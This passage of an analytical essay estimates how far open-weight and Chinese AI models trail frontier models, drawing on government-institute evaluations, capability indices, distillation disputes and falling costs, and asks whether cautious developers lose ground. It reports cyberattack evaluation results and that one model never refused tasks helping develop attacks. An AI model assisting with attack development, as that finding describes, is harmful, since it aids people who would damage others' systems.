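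The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), borrows a method from exam marking. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, and estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. The chance that a model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ))

CAISI scores ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of completing a task by ten. In spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of completing any given task. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 would complete it 93% of the time. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model lagged by about 8 months. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag, with the new Chinese model matching an OpenAI model released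 six months before it.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. In December, the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

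The table converts these lags into capability ratios by assuming, as in the running example, that the leader doubles its capability every six months.

| Follower | Date | Test | Time lag | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Progress Index | 71 days | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Progress Index | 130 days | 0.61 |
| Leading open models | January–September 2025 | UK institute, hacking | 6–10 months | 0.50–0.31 |
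| Average of best open models | October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | US institute, five fields | 8 months | 0.40 |
| Average of best open models | May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months | 0.63 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | US institute, overall | 6 months | 0.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | UK institute, hacking | 4–7 months | 0.63–0.45 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Progress Index | 95 days | 0.70 |
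| GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Epoch, hacking | 6–7 months | 0.50–0.45 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Progress Index | 64 days | 0.78 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | Progress Index | 175 days | 0.51 |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds, using METR's measurements of task length, that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months and that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. In its fitted trends, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems unlikely if open models depend on learning from the leaders, because they would have less to learn as they got closer.

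### How much the choice of test matters

Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro lags the frontier vary widely by test. DeepSeek's own results put the lag at about two months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks another Artificial Analysis index, gives 2.2 months. The UK institute found a lag of 5 months on short hacking tasks, and CAISI found 8 months overall. The six-month gap between the lowest and highest estimates is about what the careful developer in the running example would lose in five and a half years.

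Estimates of the lag differ partly because developers can prepare for public tests or accidentally include the answers in their training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4–6 months on public ones and 8–10 months on private ones. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro included two that were not public, so its longer estimate is a more credible measure of general ability than the developer's own.

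The trend depends just as much on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3. A trend line starting at these points would show the gap widening on the first paper's test and shrinking on the second's.

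Saturated benchmarks, on which most good models score close to the maximum, also hide gaps between models. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 between 95% and 99%, about the same as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. An average that includes the mathematics scores makes the two models look closer than they are on tasks that still challenge them.

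We therefore can't tell from the record whether a gap is growing by a month a year, but the record is evidence against the much faster growth that a chip shortage alone would cause. None of these series shows followers falling another five months behind each year, and the UK institute, which has used its own tests throughout, found a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025.

Amodei's view of the race is broadly consistent with this. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the top American companies seldom trail one another by more than a few months, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than 6–12 months. The 6–12 month range is longer than most of the published lags. Amodei may be counting models that Anthropic has not released, but he does not explain his method in the passage.

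### A shorter lag with a wider gap

Between September and December 2026, the gap between the frontier and Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, narrowed in time but widened in score. On September 1, Kimi K3 was at a level that proprietary models had reached about 130 days earlier. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. But on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the best open model trailed the leader by 3 points in September, according to Mozilla, while Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 11 to 12 points in December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

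Artificial Analysis occasionally changes the tests in the Intelligence Index, which may explain some of this. But the Progress Index also shows the frontier speeding up. According to Raschka's figures, the best public score rose from about 323 to 337 between June 9 and September 1, and from 337 to 368 between September 1 and December 3. A developer that stayed about three months behind would have trailed by 14 points at the start of September and by 31 in early December. If every point represents the same percentage gain in capability, that developer's capability fell relative to the leader's even though its lag in time barely changed.

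Hacking tests show how much a lag of a few months can matter after a jump in frontier capabilities. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the top American models, whose odds of success were therefore nearly seven times as high.

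### What keeps the lags short

The measured lags give a rough estimate of the diffusion rate, or how fast followers learn from the leader. Suppose the leader does research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese lab and doubles its capability every six months, and the gap has settled. The earlier formula for the settled ratio then implies a diffusion rate of about 1.6 a year if the lag is 93 days, and about 0.4 if it is eight months. Gan assumes a rate of 1.3, which lies between these estimates.

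At those rates, a careful developer with as many chips as its rival and a 10% delay would end up between three weeks and a little over two months behind. This assumes it learns from its rival as effectively as Chinese labs learn from American ones, though it may not be able to use some of the Chinese labs' methods.

Distillation is the most disputed of these methods. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

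Officials and people close to the Chinese companies disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) took a position close to the US official's, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

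Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly at hacking, which is some indirect evidence that Moonshot copied another model's answers. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests that this could explain the uneven results if most of the copied answers concerned general knowledge, programming and similar work. But a company that had simply put less effort into hacking would get the same pattern. In the UK institute's December results, the next Kimi model matched a June Anthropic model at hacking, but Moonshot could have improved through its own research or by copying different answers.

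Amazon's Ergo makes it harder to explain the lags by access to chips alone. As an American company, Amazon faces no export controls, yet its open model was 175 days behind at launch, about three months further behind than the best Chinese one, from Moonshot. Moonshot may have better researchers or methods, rely more on distillation, or have put more effort into its open model.

New restrictions may provide a better test. OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder, and Washington has restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the two changes are delaying important Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The restrictions came at about the same time, so a wider gap in 2027 would not show which mattered more.

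Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. If each new model still launched 64 days behind, a twelve-month gap would raise Moonshot's maximum lag between releases from about 8 months to about 14.

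### How cheap it becomes to match an old score

Catching up also gets easier because any fixed level of ability quickly becomes cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

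Mozilla's estimate is much lower. It found that the price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold over 45 months, or about threefold a year. The two figures measure different things, since Mozilla tracks list prices for one class of model while Epoch AI tracks the cost of achieving a score. Prices can also rise, as they did in August 2026, when DeepSeek at least doubled the price of its models' output.

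In the UK institute's hacking tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later, cost $0.28. A developer five months behind could therefore offer about the same ability on those tasks for one forty-fifth of the price.

These figures are good evidence that old abilities spread cheaply to users. They are weaker evidence that a follower can cheaply build the next model, because they measure the cost of running a model, not the cost of the research and training behind it. Mertens and colleagues found that the best models depend mostly on training compute, so the low cost of catching up helps a careful developer reach last year's frontier more than this year's.

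### Whether careful companies have fallen behind

Anthropic is the main test case, because it has adopted costly safety measures and its models have public scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives this record up to spring 2026:

| Anthropic model | Release | Score | Best score from another company by that day | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.4 | 147.3 (OpenAI's o3) | 3.9 |
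| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.7 | 147.4 (xAI's Grok 4) | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 153.5 (Google's Gemini 3 Pro) | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.3 | 155.9 (OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex) | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 | 157.7 (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro) | 1.5 |

Eight points correspond to about four months in Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models. At that rate, Anthropic was up to two months behind at its 2025 launches and less than a month behind in early 2026. The margins of error overlap in every row, so the developers' order on any one date is uncertain.

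In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) ranked GPT-5.5 first with 60 points, three ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index. According to Raschka, earlier Fable models were the first to reach the scores that Amazon's and Moonshot's best open models later matched. If Anthropic's caution has set it back more with each generation, other advantages have more than made up for the loss.

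In hacking, Anthropic seemed to take a clear lead in April with Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the UK institute's 32-step attack. Within a month, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described this as a sign that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

The lead was larger than those results suggested. Epoch AI explains that some testers used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and that scores on many of the tests were already close to the maximum. On harder tests, Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. CAISI also found this advantage, 57% to 41%, though GPT-5.5 did better on a set of hacking puzzles, 71% to 66%.

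Anthropic's success is weak evidence about alignment costs because we don't know how well it would have done without them. Its rivals have different revenues, chips, researchers and products. For example, having about 20% more chips could hide a 10% delay. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months of its lead Anthropic has given up for its mission.

Even when the length of a delay is published, its effect is hard to estimate. A reader of StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's six-week pause asked whether the company had just finished pretraining several models and would have spent those weeks improving them anyway. If so, the pause might have barely slowed the company.

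The timing also limits what we can learn from Anthropic's case. Anthropic reached the top of the Progress Index before most of its six-week delay had passed, and before its 14-day waits could have had much effect. Any lasting damage from them would appear in 2027 at the earliest. OpenAI had paused training in September, so we can't treat the gap between the two companies as one between a careful developer and one that never slows down.

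Caution would look helpful in a broader comparison between companies, probably because wealthy labs can afford both stronger models and more safeguards. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the frontier, and CAISI found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did and never refused to help develop attacks in a set of ten tasks. Being ahead may also allow Anthropic to be more cautious. Careful companies that fell behind early may have attracted too little attention to appear in these comparisons.

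### Unreleased models and automated research

Nearly all published lags compare publicly available models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If a leader finishes a model three months before releasing it, while a follower releases its own immediately, a measured lag of three months is really six. A longer delay before release would make the leader look closer to its followers even if its research had not slowed. If a careful developer holds back its best model, part of its apparent alignment cost would be this delay in release.

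Most of the record of measured leads comes from a period when people did most of the research. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible. That pattern could continue if AI speeds up copying as much as discovery. But lags, which have stayed at a few months since 2024, could start to grow if private models speed up the leaders' research more than public models speed up the followers' research.

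The frontier's progress on the Progress Index recently sped up, from about 5 points a month over the summer to about 10 in the autumn, as METR was finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's work. Moonshot's lag shortened over the same months. That is mildly encouraging for followers, but the evidence comes from two Kimi models and from a period before the new American restrictions had taken full effect.
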